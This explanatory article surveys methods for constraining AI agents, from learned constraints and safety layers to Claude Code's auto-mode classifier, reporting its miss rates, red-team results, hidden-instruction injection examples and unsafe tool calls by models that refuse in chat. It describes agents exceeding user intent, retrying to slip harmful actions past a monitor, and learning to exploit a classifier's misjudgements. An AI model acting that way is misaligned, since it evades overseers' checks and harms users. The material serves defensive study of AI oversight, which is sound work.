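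In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, their method missed a ban on one diagonal move that almost nobody would have wanted to make. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, it found the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

The missed move does little harm if the agent has the same reward as the people it learned from. The method finds prohibitions on high-reward actions, and these matter most for an agent that searches for high rewards. But an agent with a different reward might make the missed move.

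The records must also contain no violations. If the bookkeeper used the payroll account even once, in an emergency, the method can't infer that the account is off limits.

### From grids to robots

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the search through simple constraints with a neural network that estimates whether an action is permitted in a given state. In the paper's example, the shortest route to a goal crosses a bridge with a lion on it, and an expert who knows about the lion takes a longer route. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion can still learn from the expert's detour to avoid the bridge.

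One test used a simulated four-legged robot, with its state described by 113 numbers and each action by eight. The network learned that the robot must not go more than three units backwards, and the constraint also worked for two other robots. A plain classifier, trained only to tell the expert's behaviour from that of an unconstrained robot, did much worse on the other two robots. It prevented violations but forbade so much that those robots earned less reward than robots with no constraint.

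That was a favourable test of transfer because the forbidden area was the same for every robot. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that these methods generally learn to avoid the states from which breaking the original prohibition is inevitable, rather than learning the prohibition itself. For example, a program that learns from a driver who never hits a tree will avoid every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable, because a safe driver never enters those either. Whether a crash is inevitable depends on the car's brakes, so the constraint may be wrong for another car.

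The bookkeeping firm would have the same problem with its daily limit of 1,000 euros. If a debit of 300 euros arrived every evening, a careful bookkeeper would never pay out more than 700 euros before it. A program could learn the 700-euro limit from the records, but not the reason for it. If the debit later rose to 400 euros, an agent that still paid out 700 euros would break the daily limit.

Newer methods rely less on data from dangerous behavior. Some earlier ones learned partly from robots that might break the rules, which is a poor approach for real robots. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its program first learns how the robot moves, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions. If a change would have earned a higher reward, the program treats it as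 probably forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have made it.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas the new method inferred overlapped with the real ones by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.425. In five robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with the earlier one. In the best case, they fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per 1,000. The new method still has to be given the reward, and its simulated changes become less reliable as they move further from what the expert did.

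### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

A developer who can measure the danger directly doesn't need an expert. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed a safety layer, a short calculation that corrects each action before the agent carries it out. The correction is meant to keep a measured quantity, such as the temperature in a data centre, below a limit.

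A neural network learns from past data how each part of an action changes that quantity. Let c be its present value, C the limit, a the proposed action and g the list of effects that the network predicts in the current state. The value after the action is then approximately

c + g · a,

where g · a means multiplying each part of the action by its effect and adding up the results. If this exceeds C, the layer makes the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

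a* = a − λg, with λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g)).

Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees and the limit is 25. Each extra unit of computing adds 2 degrees, and each extra unit of fan speed removes 1, so g = (2, −1). The agent proposes one more unit of computing and no change to the fans, or a = (1, 0), which would raise the temperature to 26. The formula gives λ = 1/5 and a* = (0.6, 0.2). The agent adds 0.6 units of computing and 0.2 units of fan speed, and the temperature rises to exactly 25.

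A shield can make a similar correction, but it uses a hand-written model. Dalal's team learned their model from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. In four simulated tasks where a ball or a spaceship had to stay within boundaries, corrections based on this model prevented every violation in all ten training runs of each task. Agents that instead lost reward for approaching the boundaries crossed them many times.

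The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time. It also looks one step ahead, which suits physical systems that respond quickly and have some slack before the limit. The choice of data mattered more than prediction accuracy. When the team collected data by repeating a single action throughout each episode, the network predicted more accurately but the layer gave less protection, apparently because the data was less varied.

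Like a shield that picks the nearest safe value, such a layer could adjust the amount of a payment but not its payee. Someone also has to choose which quantity to limit and what the limit should be.

### A model that judges each action

Many harms can't be measured with a sensor the way temperature can. For these, a system can use a language model to classify a proposed action as acceptable or not. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with this kind of check.

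According to Anthropic, auto mode lets some actions through without a check, such as reading files and editing those in the project. A Claude model, called the classifier, judges the rest. Its instructions include more than 20 rules in ordinary language about what to block, such as destroying data or switching off security logs. The classifier is therefore partly a blocklist, but its rules describe effects, and the model uses what it learned in training to decide whether an action has them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

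The classifier works in two stages. The quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The second stage re-examines whatever the first flags, and reduced false blocks to 0.4%. But it also let through some harmful actions that the first stage had flagged. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, misses rose from 6.6% to 17%.

Those 52 cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history.

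Miss rates on other sets of harmful actions were lower. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. Anthropic found that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study where paid testers refused 13.6% of them. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, attacked the classifier for two weeks. Anthropic's improvements then reduced misses on those attacks from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic warns that this isn't the rate in real use.

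besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test that found a much higher miss rate. The test used 128 scenarios that varied how much damage an action could do, among other things. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 others. Even among the kinds of action that the classifier judges, it missed 70.3%. The summary is second-hand, and another AI model did much of the grading, with human checks. Still, the gap between 5.7% and 81% shows that a miss rate means little without a description of the cases tested.

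False blocks also depend on the training examples. *Parallax* (2026) describes a guard with a classifier trained on text containing hidden instructions rather than on agents' actions. When the classifier checked every action, the guard blocked 18 of 50 legitimate ones. The classifier caused 14 of these errors by labeling ordinary emails and file changes as attacks, with complete confidence.

### Refusals that don't carry over

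Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, an approach that needs no separate guard. Much of the training and testing uses conversation, so a model might refuse to describe an action but still carry it out.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested models with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: a plain chat message, a request to a model with tools, and a request with tools that also put pressure on the model. Each field had five tools, such as one for wire transfers and one for changing grades. The researchers used twenty hand-written checks, one per tool, to identify unsafe calls, such as those that left out a required approval.

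The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests in chat, and how often they then made an unsafe call for a request they had refused:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

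Command R did best partly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Neither a model's size nor its refusal rate in chat was a good predictor of its behaviour with tools.

Explicit safety reminders helped every model, but unevenly. Compared with neutral instructions, they reduced Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%. Gupta's team also found that an internal signal that accompanies refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring this signal prevented some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

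All five models are older and less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so their rates may not apply to current agents. The versions with tools also named the tools, so the wording may account for part of the gap. The models only proposed a single call, which nobody carried out. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume a model that behaves well in chat will also behave well with tools.

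### What a perfect test score allows

Suppose the owner of the bookkeeping agent tests a classifier on 3,000 harmful payments and it blocks them all. If its true miss rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the owner can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the classifier would miss about 100 of 100,000 harmful attempts. Lowering the limit to one miss in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a miss.

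Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, made 720 attempts to mislead each of three Claude models with hidden instructions while auto mode was on, and none succeeded. If the 720 attempts were independent tests, the true success rate could be as high as 0.42%, or about 420 successes in 100,000 attempts. But the attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. If repeats of a scenario always had the same result, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the limit is 4.1%, or about 4,100 successes in 100,000 attempts.

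The score is also weak evidence of how well the classifier works by itself. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average, so the models already resisted nearly all of them.

Each of these limits holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test set. Suppose 1% of real attempts are of a kind the owner never tested, such as changes to supplier records through an imported spreadsheet, and the classifier misses all of them. It would then miss at least 1,000 of 100,000 attempts, ten times the limit the owner had calculated. The owner would not discover these misses by adding more test cases drawn in the same way as before.

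The higher a classifier's miss rate, the more likely an agent is to get a harmful action through by trying repeatedly. Auto mode asks the user to step in after three refusals in a row. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions, independently each time, an agent that tried three different ones would get at least one through 43% of the time. A real classifier's decisions about related actions would probably be correlated, which could raise or lower that figure.

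### Compared with a written list

A classifier can judge combinations that nobody has listed. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to raise a standing order for rent to 1,200. The landlord's notice contains a hidden instruction to redirect a different standing order to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of tool names can't separate them. A model that understands the user's request can distinguish them without a rule about standing orders. It might also detect that a bookkeeping agent is about to pay the same invoice twice.

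However, nobody can tell which actions the classifier will allow by inspecting it. A solver proved that two Cedar rules block every payment to a stranger among 18 trillion possible payments. No comparable method exists for a large language model that classifies conversations, so a developer has to test cases one by one.

Sharma and colleagues did this kind of testing more systematically. They tested five guards, including auto mode, on calls that a task doesn't need, whether or not an agent had proposed them. They weighted an irreversible payment to someone else 27 times as heavily as a needless look at a file. The share of needless calls that got through depended on which AI model made the decisions. It also changed when the researchers repeated the same questions, which wouldn't happen with Cedar.

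Corrections to a learned guard are less predictable too. Adding a rule to a blocklist can only increase what it refuses. When Anthropic improved its classifier after Apollo's attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks in the final test set that the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The owner of a learned guard therefore has to repeat the old tests after every change.

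A low average error rate also gives little protection against an agent that searches for the highest payoff, as with the list that missed one harmful action in 40. If a classifier wrongly allowed 0.1% of the 18 trillion payments, the agent could make 18 billion payments that should have been blocked. Most of these might be payments that no agent would want to make, but if the agent's training rewards whatever gets past the classifier, the agent may learn to choose the payments that the classifier misjudges. The classifier would then be wrong about a far larger share of the agent's payments than of the payments the developer tested.

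Anthropic has added prohibitions that even the user can't override, such as a ban on sending secrets to outsiders. These are firmer than the other rules because apparent consent can't cancel them, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action sends a secret. Comparing a payee's account number with a list requires no such judgement. The bookkeeping firm could therefore use its list of 40 suppliers to restrict who gets paid and a classifier to look for duplicate invoices, where a miss would send money to a supplier who can return it.
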